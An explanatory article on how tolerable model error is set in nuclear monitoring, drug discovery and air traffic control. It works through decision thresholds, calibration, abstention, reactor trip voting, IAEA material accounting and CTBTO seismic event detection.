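# How much model uncertainty is tolerated in nuclear monitoring, drug discovery and air traffic control

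## What does it mean to tolerate a model's uncertainty?

Model uncertainty is doubt about whether a particular output of a predictive model is right, and about how often outputs of that kind are wrong. Every machine-learning model has some, because it learns from a limited sample of data and fits that sample only approximately. Whoever uses the model has to decide how much uncertainty to accept. That decision depends mostly on what happens after a wrong output, which differs greatly between nuclear monitoring, drug discovery and air traffic control. Safety engineers use a related term, tolerable risk, which the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines as the level of risk that is socially acceptable in a given context. For example, the tolerable risk for an aircraft is different when it carries paying passengers than when it is in military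 service.

In *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring*, four staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues, 2025) used a training simulator to build a fault detector for the pumps that circulate water through the core of a boiling water reactor. They recorded four hours of normal full-power running and trained a neural network to compress and then rebuild seven readings, such as pump flow and seal pressure. Such a network rebuilds normal readings well and abnormal ones badly, so a large error signals a possible fault. At a working plant, engineers would lose some hours checking a false alarm. If the network missed a failing seal, the damage would continue until another instrument or a breakdown revealed it. Sometimes the fault is in the sensor rather than the machine, which also matters because a reactor with enough faulty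 core sensors cuts power or shuts down as a precaution. Nuclear Engineering International puts the lost revenue at millions of dollars a day.

In drug discovery, a model typically produces a ranking. For example, it might score a million molecules for their chance of blocking a protein involved in a disease, and chemists then make and test the hundred with the highest scores. If eighty of them do nothing, the laboratory loses money and some weeks, but no patient is harmed. Missing a good molecule because it scored low may be a much larger loss, but nobody notices because the molecule is never made or tested.

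When an airliner has to climb through another aircraft's level, the controller needs to know how fast it will climb, which depends on its mass, a figure the controller does not have. An error in the forecast can hide a real conflict, so that two aircraft come closer than the rules allow unless someone notices in time. It can also predict a conflict that would not have happened, leading the controller to turn an aircraft unnecessarily. Similar forecasts have less urgent uses. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning describes a neural network that estimates climb and descent rates for EUROCONTROL, the body that manages traffic flow across Europe. That system computes about 300 million trajectories a day, and a wrong climb rate there distorts a forecast of how busy a piece of airspace will be.

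### The basic terms

A false alarm is a report of an event or defect that is not there, and a miss is a failure to report one that is. Most models output a score or a probability, and people or software act when it rises above a level called the decision threshold. Lowering the threshold gives fewer misses but more false alarms, so the right setting depends on how serious the consequences of each are.

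The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among all the cases the system sees. Suppose a detector catches 90% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy readings. If 10 out of 10,000 readings contain a fault, it finds 9 of them and raises about 100 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in twelve is real. If 1,000 of the 10,000 readings contain a fault, the same detector raises 900 true alarms and 90 false ones, so about ten alarms in eleven are real.

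A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If a model gives 200 molecules a 90% chance of being active and about 180 prove active in the laboratory, it is well calibrated at that level; if only 120 do, it is overconfident. Calibration differs from skill. In a library where one molecule in 100 is active, a model that gives every molecule a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but cannot help a chemist choose among them.

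Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness or noise in the data, and more training data does not remove it. For instance, radar positions jitter, so EUROCONTROL smoothed the climb rates it calculated from them before training its network. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more or better data can reduce it. Aircraft mass is an example, because the airline knows it but the controller does not.

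Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti (2026), in *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace*, measured how much radar data can close that gap. Their method starts with up to 400 simple climb models fitted to past flights of the same aircraft type, compares each one with the radar returns that arrive every six seconds, and gives more weight to those that match. BADA, the industry's standard performance model, made one forecast at the start of the climb and missed the time of reaching the top by 95.6 seconds on average, while the adaptive method missed by 5.2 seconds. Part of that improvement arises because the adaptive method keeps updating its forecast during the climb, and the time is easier to predict nearer the top. When the researchers restarted BADA from each new altitude reading, it missed by 12.7 seconds, so the drop from 12.7 to 5.2 is the fairer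 measure of what the method learned about the individual aircraft. The method also produces an uncertainty band around each forecast, but Pepper and colleagues left the calibration of those bands to later work, so their reliability has not yet been measured.

A model's operational design domain is the range of conditions and inputs for which developers built and tested it. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the training data. Villarreal and colleagues trained a second network to name the fault, using 500 simulated examples of each of six malfunctions, and the two networks together did well on those six. Performance fell when they tried a leaking heat exchanger tube, which was outside the networks' domain, because the seven readings they used were not enough to characterise such a leak. More hours of the same readings would probably not have helped. The networks needed different readings,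 and the simulator had recorded 46, from which the researchers had picked seven by expert judgement. Even a small change in conditions can take a model outside its domain. The National Academies describe racing drones that beat the Swiss champion by half a second and then lost easily to human pilots once the track was slightly different.

Abstention means that the model gives no answer and passes the case to a person or a fallback system. A self-assessing system estimates how reliable its own output is and uses that estimate to decide whether to answer, warn, abstain or hand over. EUROCONTROL's climb-rate network is a modest example. Under the safety requirements that EASA reproduces, the network must return an error code if it can detect an incorrect prediction, and the surrounding software must have another way to calculate the rate, such as from a BADA table. A network can be wrong with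 no internal sign of it, so the surrounding software must also check each prediction against set criteria. Software in that role is called a runtime monitor, a separate function that checks a model during use and intervenes when the model crosses a limit.

Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for its use, and a safety case is the document that sets out the argument. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) provide a small part of such an argument in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*. They built a simulator for training and testing AI controllers, and wanted to show that it reproduces the 31 practice exercises that human trainees work through. Instructors suggested that a mismatch would make a practical difference only if it exceeded 500 feet vertically or 2.5 nautical miles sideways. The average error stayed well below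 both limits in every exercise. This comparison is meaningful because the instructors could judge how a mismatch would affect the traffic. However, an average can hide a much larger error for a single aircraft.

### A known error rate and an unknown one

Tolerating a model's uncertainty can mean accepting a known error rate. For example, a model may be wrong once in 100 cases, a figure nobody disputes, and the people using it plan for those errors. It can also mean accepting that nobody knows the error rate very well. People often confuse the two, but simple arithmetic shows the difference.

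A model that made 1,000 errors in 100,000 tests has an error rate of 1%, and luck in the choice of tests is very unlikely to have shifted that figure by even a tenth of a percentage point. Its owner can plan for about 100 errors in 10,000 uses. A model that made no errors in 50 tests has a record that looks better, but a wide range of true error rates could have produced it.

| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 50 tests | Expected errors in 10,000 uses |
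|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 10 |
| 1% | 61% | 100 |
| 3% | 22% | 300 |
| 6% | 5% | 600 |

For the model that passed all 50 tests, the upper limit on the error rate is 5.8% at 95% confidence, because a model with a higher error rate would fail at least one of 50 tests more than 95% of the time. Its true error rate could therefore be a tenth of the other model's known 1% rate, or nearly six times that rate. Lowering the upper limit to 1% takes 299 tests without an error.

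Whether doubt about a model's error rate matters depends on who is deciding. A chemist choosing one molecule can act on an average estimate. If every error rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, no errors in 50 tests gives an estimate of one in 52, or about 2%. An operator who plans to install the model at twenty plants is in a worse position, because if the true rate is 5%, it is probably 5% at all of them, and lower rates at some plants won't offset higher rates at others. For a regulator who requires evidence of a rate below 1%, the 50 tests are not enough.

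The arithmetic also assumes that the test cases resemble those the model will meet in use. The 27 one-hour test runs prepared for the reactor-pump study all covered the six malfunctions used in training, so even a perfect score would not have shown how the model would handle the tube leak. In drug discovery, a laboratory learns its ranking model's false-alarm rate quite accurately because it tests the molecules at the top of the list, but it learns very little about misses because it discards the rest.

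A known error rate can still be too high. The National Academies compared a 5% error rate on ImageNet, an excellent result on that standard image-recognition test, with software standards that enable critical subsystems to have failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is rough, since a wrong image label causes a system failure only if nothing downstream catches it. But measuring the error rate more carefully would not make such a model reliable enough for a critical subsystem. The model would need a lower error rate, or a surrounding system that can handle its errors.

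When nobody can credibly estimate a model's error rate, one option is to assume it always fails. Where failure could have significant consequences, advice in Operations Engineer is to set an AI component's failure probability to 1 until techniques exist to assess its uncertainty. The rest of the installation must then be safe even if the AI is wrong every time. This rule is severe, but it still allows AI to be added to a system that is already safe without it, which seems to be how a good deal of current nuclear work uses AI.

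### What the three sectors cover

Nuclear monitoring covers monitoring and protecting reactors, accounting for nuclear material so that none goes missing unnoticed, and detecting nuclear tests. At reactors, developers and regulators are trying AI on sensor data and inspection images. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2026) led a joint trial of two image-analysis applications with industry. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international exercise on live plant data, whose participants discussed using AI as a second analysis beside conventional methods. In material accounting, image recognition can help inspectors sort surveillance footage, and in test detection, statistical models help sort seismic signals before human analysts review them.

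Drug discovery runs from the choice of a biological target to the selection of a compound for human trials. Models predict the shapes of proteins, rank existing molecules, propose new ones, and estimate how a compound will be absorbed or whether it will be toxic. Researchers normally test these predictions in laboratory experiments before a wrong one could affect a patient.

Air traffic control covers keeping aircraft apart, ordering arrivals and departures, and managing traffic so that no part of the airspace receives more than its controllers can handle. It does not include equipment on board the aircraft. The AI tools in EASA's air traffic examples estimate climb and descent rates or help to space arrivals, while people make the decisions. AI agents that issue instructions to aircraft are still limited to simulation. Pepper and colleagues report that assessors rated a rules-based agent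 in the UK simulator unsatisfactory in all four competencies in January 2025 and satisfactory in three of them by August. The August result was close to a pass on a trainee's first simulator exam.

Three questions follow. Why does the same mistake do so much more harm in one of these sectors than in another? How do engineers and regulators turn a limit on harm into a limit on a single model, and what evidence do they ask for before anyone may use the model? When a system estimates how reliable each of its outputs is, how far can that estimate be trusted?

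## When is an uncertain prediction worth acting on?

If a model gives a 10% chance that a pump seal is failing, an engineer still has to decide whether to open the pump. The usual method is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, calculated by multiplying each possible cost by its probability and adding the results. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that costs can be measured in wasted hours or the severity of an illness instead of money, provided that they all use the same unit and baseline.

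### Deriving the decision threshold

Let p be the probability that the fault is real, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. An engineer who acts can lose only through a false alarm, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_false. An engineer who does nothing can lose only through a miss, at an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

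(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

Collecting the terms in p on one side gives the decision threshold:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for acting is a 50% probability. It falls to 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and rises to 99% if a false alarm is 99 times as bad as a miss. Only the ratio matters. It can therefore be right to act on a prediction that is probably wrong. Elkan's example is a bank that declines a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

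Correct decisions often have costs too. In an example from *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, an undetected disease costs 95 units, a detected and treated one costs 15, and an unneeded intervention costs 5. Detection therefore saves 80 units, so the risk threshold for intervening is 5 / (5 + 80), or 5.9%. Leaving out the cost of treatment would give 5 / (5 + 95), or 5%.

Many developers never make this calculation. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, warns that its default threshold of 50% is probably not the best one for the task. Accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right, also counts both kinds of error as equally bad. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,610 papers from three conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at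 two of them.

The formula also needs a calibrated p. Elkan describes a simple type of classifier that ranks cases well but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1, so its users have to choose a threshold by testing several on real data.

### Adding the option to abstain

A model that can pass a case to a person gives its user a third choice. Chow analysed this choice in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and returned to it in 1970. He assumed that rejecting a character is worse than reading it correctly but better than misreading it. Under that assumption, the best rule is to reject a character when the probability of its most likely reading is too low. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers.

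For a fault detector, let c be the cost of abstaining. Abstaining is cheaper than doing nothing when c < p × C_miss, so when p is above c / C_miss. It is cheaper than acting when c < (1 − p) × C_false, so when p is below 1 − c / C_false. Between those two limits, the model should abstain. The band exists only if the lower limit is below the upper one, which requires

c < (C_false × C_miss) / (C_false + C_miss)

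*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the same condition. Abstaining is worthwhile only if its loss is smaller than the expected loss from classifying a case exactly on the ordinary threshold, where that expected loss is highest. If each type of error has a loss of 1, the loss from abstaining must be below 0.5.

Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 99 and an engineer's review costs 0.5. Review then has the lowest expected cost when the predicted probability is between about 0.5% (0.5 / 99) and 50% (1 − 0.5 / 1). At a probability of 10%, the expected cost is 9.9 for doing nothing, 0.9 for acting and 0.5 for a review. If a review cost 0.9, this range would shrink to between 0.9% and 10%, and if it cost more than 0.99, the range would disappear.

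This calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer misses one real fault in twenty, each review adds an expected loss of 0.05 × 99 × p. The top of the band then drops from 50% to about 8%, and above that it is better to act at once. Hu's general version of the rule can account for this because it allows abstention to carry a larger loss when the fault is real than when it is not.

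Chow's 1970 paper implies that abstaining also has diminishing returns and that, with two possible answers, even the best-chosen abstentions remove at most one error for every two cases passed on for review. The cost of an abstention is also hard to estimate. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes an alternative in which the user fixes the share of cases that the model must answer. This suits a team with a fixed number of reviewers, but it no longer ensures that each review is worth its cost.

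A model needs precise probabilities only near the thresholds where the decision changes. With equal error costs of 1 and an abstention cost of 0.2, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that a probability of 88% leads to the same decision as one of 96%, since both exceed 80%. But when misses have a very high cost, the lower threshold is close to zero, and checking whether a model can distinguish 0.3% from 0.8% takes thousands of cases. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that if the probabilities are wrong, Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections.

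### Rare events

When the event being detected is rare, almost all of the alarms from even a good detector can be false. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. Among a million people, the test gives 99 true positives and 9,999 false ones, so just under 1% of the positive results are correct.

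If a fault detector had the same figures and a miss were 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the probability that an alarm was real would be slightly below the 1% threshold for acting. Counting a false alarm as a loss of 1, the expected loss would be 0.97 from ignoring the alarm and 0.99 from acting on it. A review with a loss of 0.5 would be better than either, so the detector would be useful for choosing what an engineer looks at but poorly suited to triggering automatic action.

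Catching every fault would hardly help, because about 99% of alarms would still be false. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would make about half of the alarms real. Axelsson, who studied break-ins to computer networks, expected that a security officer who met mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all of them. A false alarm therefore takes up staff time and also makes staff less likely to respond to the next real alarm.

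A model's own probabilities can be badly wrong for the same reason. Real faults are scarce, so developers often train on data in which faults are much more common than in service, as Villarreal and colleagues did with their simulated pump malfunctions. Elkan proved a formula for correcting the probabilities afterwards, which is easiest to follow in odds, the chance of a fault divided by the chance of no fault. Suppose half the training cases were faulty and the model gives a 99% chance of a fault, or odds of 99 to 1. In service, one case in 10,000 is faulty, so the starting odds are 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 1. The corrected odds are 99 to 9,999, a probability of just under 1%. The correction works only if faults and healthy readings each look the same in service as they did in training.

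### Why the same error costs different amounts

The severity of the harm is the most obvious factor, but whether it can be undone matters nearly as much. A chemist can in principle return to a molecule the laboratory passed over, but nobody can undo a collision. Keeping a choice open also has value when better information is coming. Economists call this option value, and the Norwegian government's *Disasters and irreversible effects* explains that acting immediately is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds it. This favours easily reversed actions, such as inspections, over ones that are not.

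Waiting helps only while there is time to use the new information. A review that takes three minutes is useless to a controller who has two minutes to separate a pair of aircraft. Abstaining therefore becomes riskier as time runs out, and the abstention band can shrink to zero.

Later checks reduce the expected damage from a miss. If an undetected fault would cause 10,000 units of damage, and another instrument would catch 99% of such faults in time, the expected damage falls to about 100 units. But the other instrument has to fail independently, because two monitors that read the same faulty sensor will probably miss the same fault. Engineers must also avoid counting a check twice. In air traffic control, if p is already the chance of a collision after every later check, the expected damage from a miss should not be reduced again for those checks. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic,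 Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar mistake in medicine, where doctors can count a bad outcome both in the probability of disease and in the harm the disease causes.

As long as the harms from individual errors simply add up, the number of decisions affects the total harm and the workload but not the threshold. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes showing hospital clinicians how many alerts each threshold would produce, so that they can choose one they have the staff to handle. Sometimes capacity alone sets the threshold. If a laboratory can make only 100 molecules, the threshold is the score of the hundredth-ranked molecule.

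Who bears the harm also matters. Djulbegovic and colleagues include the patient's values in the treatment threshold, so doubling the weight a patient gives to bleeding caused by a blood-thinning drug doubles the threshold. At a power plant or an airline, the people who choose the threshold are usually not the only ones at risk. The operator pays for false alarms, while neighbours or passengers bear part of the harm from misses. An operator that counted only its own losses would therefore set the threshold too high.

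### One classifier in three sectors

A hypothetical calibrated classifier sorts 10,000 cases into four groups by the probability that each case is a real event. It gives 9,000 cases a probability of 0.1%, 800 cases 2%, 150 cases 10% and 50 cases 60%. Seventy of the 10,000 cases are real events.

Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit in every sector. In drug discovery, a false alarm means making a molecule that does nothing, and a miss causes a loss of 4 units because other molecules may do the same job. In air traffic control, a false alarm means an unnecessary turn, and a miss causes an average loss of 19 units because controllers notice most conflicts anyway. In nuclear monitoring, a false alarm means a few hours of inspection, and a miss causes a loss of 199 units because a failing seal can wreck a pump. These values are invented. The last three columns of the table show the total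 loss under each policy.

| Act on | False alarms | Misses | Drug discovery | Air traffic control | Nuclear monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% group only | 20 | 40 | **180** | 780 | 7,980 |
| 10% and above | 155 | 25 | 255 | **630** | 5,130 |
| 2% and above | 939 | 9 | 975 | 1,110 | **2,730** |
| Every case | 9,930 | 0 | 9,930 | 9,930 | 9,930 |

The policy with the lowest loss differs by sector, although the classifier is the same. The formula's thresholds of 20%, 5% and 0.5% lead to the same three policies. At the default threshold of 50%, the nuclear operator would act only on the 60% group and incur nearly three times the minimum loss.

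However, the costs depend more on the action than on the sector. If the plant responded to an alarm by shutting down the reactor instead of sending an engineer, a false alarm might cost 100 units. The threshold would then rise to 33%, and the plant should act only on the 60% group.

In this example, a rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can be enough to choose which scores to act on. Acting on scores of 10% and above is best when a miss is 9 to 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and acting on scores of 2% and above is best when it is 49 to 999 times as bad. An engineer who is unsure whether the ratio is 100 or 500 can still choose the 2% threshold. Flores and colleagues similarly propose comparing models by averaging the harm from errors over the range of ratios that experts consider plausible.

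Wrong probabilities can do more damage. If only 0.2% of the cases in the 2% group were real, the nuclear operator would spend about 800 units inspecting that group to avoid about 320 units of harm.

### Harms that nobody can price

The strongest objection to cost-benefit analysis concerns catastrophes. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, argues that the analysis is difficult under deep uncertainty, when nobody can estimate a probability with reasonable confidence. Catastrophes often involve deep uncertainty because they are extremely rare or have never happened. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) adds that decision science has no agreed method for such cases.

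If the loss from a miss is a billion times the loss from a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a probability of about one in a billion. No operating record is long enough to show whether a model's estimate of one in a billion should have been one in ten million. That difference multiplies the expected loss by 100, so the result depends almost entirely on a number that somebody made up.

A precautionary approach would restrict a dangerous activity without waiting for a reliable probability. In *Uncertainty*, Farber (2012) looks for a middle way, using mathematical tools that do not require precise probabilities. Adding up costs also raises a moral objection that better data would not answer, because it allows an operator's savings to outweigh a small chance of death for people who never agreed to the risk. In *Embedding (some) benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with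 deep uncertainty*, Lempert (2014) makes the related point that in climate policy, reducing everything to one best estimate can conflict with people's differing values.

Defenders of the formula reply that nobody can avoid comparing misses with false alarms, because any threshold implies how much worse one is than the other. Acting only when the probability is at least p means treating one miss as equal to (1 − p) / p false alarms. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. With a threshold of 5%, he would be treating it as 19 times as bad. A plant that responds to alarms only above a probability of 10% is treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, even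 if nobody there has ever put a monetary value on an accident.

This is a good reason to state the ratio openly, so that the people at risk can dispute it. Stating the ratio does not make it fair, and doing so works only when the model's score is a real probability. For an unprecedented accident, a score of 10% may not correspond to any known frequency, in which case no ratio can be calculated from it.

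It is more practical to limit what a wrong output can do before choosing a threshold. Operations Engineer has a rule that does this by assuming the AI always fails, and regulators' numerical limits on severe accidents serve a similar purpose. If separate protection keeps the reactor safe whatever the model does, the remaining costs are mostly inspections, repairs and lost output, which a plant can estimate reasonably well. The protection can fail too, but engineers may find it easier to establish its reliability than a neural network's.

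## What do missed events and false alarms cost in nuclear monitoring?

The protection system that keeps a reactor safe when a model is wrong can also miss events and raise false alarms. It compares readings such as pressure and coolant flow with fixed limits. When readings cross a limit, the system trips the reactor, meaning it inserts control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction. If it misses a dangerous condition, the core may produce more heat than the cooling can remove, and the fuel can melt. Regulators' limits on core damage therefore allow very few misses.

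A needless trip mainly costs money, because the plant sells no electricity until it restarts. It also carries some risk. Just after a trip, the fuel still gives off heat at around 6% of full power, so the cooling equipment has to respond correctly every time, and frequent trips mean more chances for it to fail.

### Four channels and a vote

Many reactors measure each important quantity with four separate channels and trip when at least two of them call for it. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of staying silent when it should call for a trip, and a 1% chance of calling for one when nothing is wrong. If the channels fail independently, the system misses a real demand only when three or four of them stay silent:

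4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

That is about 4 in a million. A needless trip takes two or more false calls, and four channels form six possible pairs. Three or four false calls add very little, so the chance is about 6 × 0.01² × 0.99², or 6 in 10,000. The number of votes required works like a decision threshold, as the other possible rules show.

| Votes needed to trip | Chance of missing a real demand | Chance of a needless trip |
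|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1 in 100 million | 3.9% |
| 2 of 4 | 4 in a million | 6 in 10,000 |
| 3 of 4 | 6 in 10,000 | 4 in a million |
| 4 of 4 | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |

Two out of four is a compromise that favours safety, since it makes a miss about 150 times less likely than a needless trip.

These figures depend on the channels failing independently. If 5% of each channel's faults come from a cause that affects all four at once, such as a shared design error, the chance of a common fault is 5% of 1%, or 5 in 10,000. The remaining independent faults add only about 3 in a million, so the chance of a miss is also about 5 in 10,000, more than 100 times the original figure. Needless trips increase much less, from 6 to about 10 in 10,000. Adding more channels of the same kind would hardly reduce misses, because the common fault would disable them too.

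Four copies of one neural network would probably share far more than 5% of their faults, because they have the same training data, with the same gaps. Three more copies of Villarreal and colleagues' pump-monitoring networks would have had the same trouble with a leaking heat exchanger tube. If the copies always failed together, the chance of a miss would return to 1%, as with a single channel.

A backup that works in a different way helps much more. If it fails once in 100 demands, independently of the first system, the chance that both fail is 5 in a million. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, recommends this kind of diversity. It also warns of common-cause failure when several reactor sites use the same AI system.

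A model can increase risk even if it isn't part of the protection system. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of an AI system that analyses a plant's turbine maintenance records and identifies work that could be cut. A wrong recommendation doesn't affect the reactor directly, but with less maintenance the turbine may trip more often, and those trips can lead to reactor trips. Suppose reactor trips rise from one a year to three. If protection fails on 5 demands in 10,000, the expected number of protection failures rises from 0.0005 to 0.0015 a year. An operator who counted only the savings on maintenance would overlook this added risk.

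### Accounting for plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. If it misses a diversion, a country could obtain the material for a bomb. A false alarm leads to an investigation and, if inspectors cannot resolve it, may cast suspicion on a country that has done nothing wrong.

The basic unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the IAEA sets this at 8 kg of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235. These amounts allow for losses during manufacture, so a finished weapon might contain less.

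Inspectors also have to find a diversion in time. The IAEA estimates that a country with everything prepared could make weapon components from plutonium metal in 7 to 10 days, from pure plutonium compounds in one to three weeks, and from plutonium still inside used reactor fuel in one to three months. The 2001 edition of the glossary gave matching goals for detecting an abrupt diversion: within one month for unirradiated material that is directly usable in weapons, three months for such material in irradiated fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or irradiation.

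These numbers began as the judgements of an advisory group, which in 1977 proposed the first values for quantity, time, detection probability and false-alarm probability. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group described them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

The detection probability determines how many items inspectors check. IAEA uses levels of 20%, 50% and 90%, and an approximate formula for the number of items:

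n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items in the store, β is the accepted chance of a miss, and D is the number of items a diverter would have to tamper with. If a store holds 200 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium, someone who wants 8 kg has to empty four, so inspectors need to check 11 cans for a 20% chance of picking at least one empty one, 32 for a 50% chance and 88 for a 90% chance.

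A careful diverter might instead take 200 g from each of 40 cans. Checking 12 cans would then be enough for a 90% chance of picking an affected one, but the inspector would have to notice that it was 10% short. Measurements from outside the can have an uncertainty of 1% to 10%, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and laboratory analysis of a sample 0.1% to 1%. If the uncertainty were 10%, the shortage would look like ordinary measurement error.

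Measurement error is a much bigger problem at a reprocessing plant, where plutonium flows through tanks and pipes as a liquid. Inspectors cannot count it, so they calculate a material balance, which is the opening stock plus what came in, minus what went out and the closing stock. The result should be zero but in practice never is, and accountants call the difference "material unaccounted for".

A large plant might separate 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If measurements of that flow have a standard error of 1%, the annual balance is uncertain by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Keeping false alarms to 1% then requires an alarm threshold of about 186 kg. A loss of 8 kg would trigger the alarm only 1.3% of the time, compared with 1% when nothing is missing. The next table shows how the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss depends on measurement error and the accepted false alarm rate, assuming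 normally distributed errors.

| Measurement error | Uncertainty in the annual balance | Detection with 5% false alarms | Detection with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 kg | 6% | 1.3% |
| 0.1% | 8 kg | 26% | 9% |
| 0.03% | 2.4 kg | 95% | 84% |

The choice between the last two columns arises in practice. In 2001 the IAEA usually set the false-alarm probability at 5% or less, while the 2022 edition gives 1% as its example. With a measurement error of 0.1%, lowering the false-alarm probability from 5% to 1% would cut the probability of detection from 26% to 9%.

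Calculating the material balance every month helps detect a sudden theft. Monthly flow is about 667 kg, so a 1% error is 6.7 kg, and a loss of 8 kg in one month has a 13% chance of raising an alarm. Monthly balances help much less if someone takes 0.7 kg a month for a year, because each one has only a 1.3% chance of raising an alarm. Inspectors also can't average away all of the error. The IAEA distinguishes random errors, which shrink with repeated measurement, from systematic errors, such as those caused by a badly calibrated instrument, which do not.

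A diverter can hide a theft inside this expected error, which the IAEA calls diversion into material unaccounted for. Accounting alone therefore cannot protect a large plant, so inspectors also rely on seals, cameras and, at some plants, an almost continuous presence. Machine learning could help them review the footage or notice an odd pattern in tank levels. But a model given only the same balances has the same 80 kg of uncertainty, however well it is trained.

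### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, but its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide network of sensors that detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the sea and air, and radioactive particles and gases. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of the 321 planned stations had been installed and certified by the end of 2025.

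The stations send their recordings to a data centre in Vienna, where software marks a detection when a seismic signal rises well above the recent background. A second program then groups detections from different stations into events. The data centre produces automatic event lists about one, four and six hours after the signals arrive. *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023) points out that these lists would be the centre's first products to indicate a suspicious explosion. Analysts then review the third list to produce the Reviewed Event Bulletin. They correct arrival times, delete events that the program assembled from unrelated signals, and add events that it missed.

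From 2001 the centre used a program called Global Association, which lays a grid over the Earth and searches each cell for combinations of detections that an event there could have produced. NET-VISA, its intended replacement, uses Bayesian statistics. It scores each candidate event by dividing the probability of the detections if the event happened by their probability if they were noise or the trailing echoes of other signals. The program starts with trial events built from individual detections, moves them and reassigns detections to improve the fit, and discards candidates with low scores.

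NET-VISA uses events that analysts have already reviewed to estimate how each station behaves. It can therefore treat an event as less likely to be real if a nearby, sensitive station recorded nothing. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) applies the same idea to separating valid events from false ones in an automatic list, because human analysts also treat such missing detections as an important sign of a false event.

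Between July 2018 and July 2019, the older program, Global Association, missed about 30% of the events in the reviewed bulletin, while NET-VISA missed about 14%. This reduction is close to the 60% that *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports for earlier work. NET-VISA missed fewer events without increasing the share of its own events that did not appear in the reviewed bulletin, which was about 53%, compared with 56% for Global Association.

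Those figures overstate the false alarms, because the bulletin leaves out real events that too few stations recorded. They may also understate the misses, because analysts start from the automatic lists, and an event that neither the software nor the analysts noticed does not count as a miss. A test on events from 2013 that seismologists had confirmed separately avoids this problem. In that test, NET-VISA found 93 events missing from both the older program's list and the analysts' bulletin, while the analysts found 8 that neither program did.

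In another trial, two analysts examined 116 additional NET-VISA candidates from three days that the centre had already reviewed. They accepted 42 as real, but only six met the standard for the official bulletin. From January 2018 the centre showed all its analysts NET-VISA's extra candidates in addition to the older list. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues (2023) found in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* that the number of events analysts confirmed rose by about 4.6%.

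A false event on the list only takes up some of an analyst's time, so the centre can accept many of them. NET-VISA's developers counted a missed event as ten times as bad as a false one when they chose how much past data the system should learn from. Applied to individual events, that ratio would mean listing anything with a probability above 1 in 11, or about 9%. The ratio seems reasonable for the earthquakes that take up most of the analysts' time, but a missed nuclear test would surely be far more than ten times as bad as a few wasted minutes.

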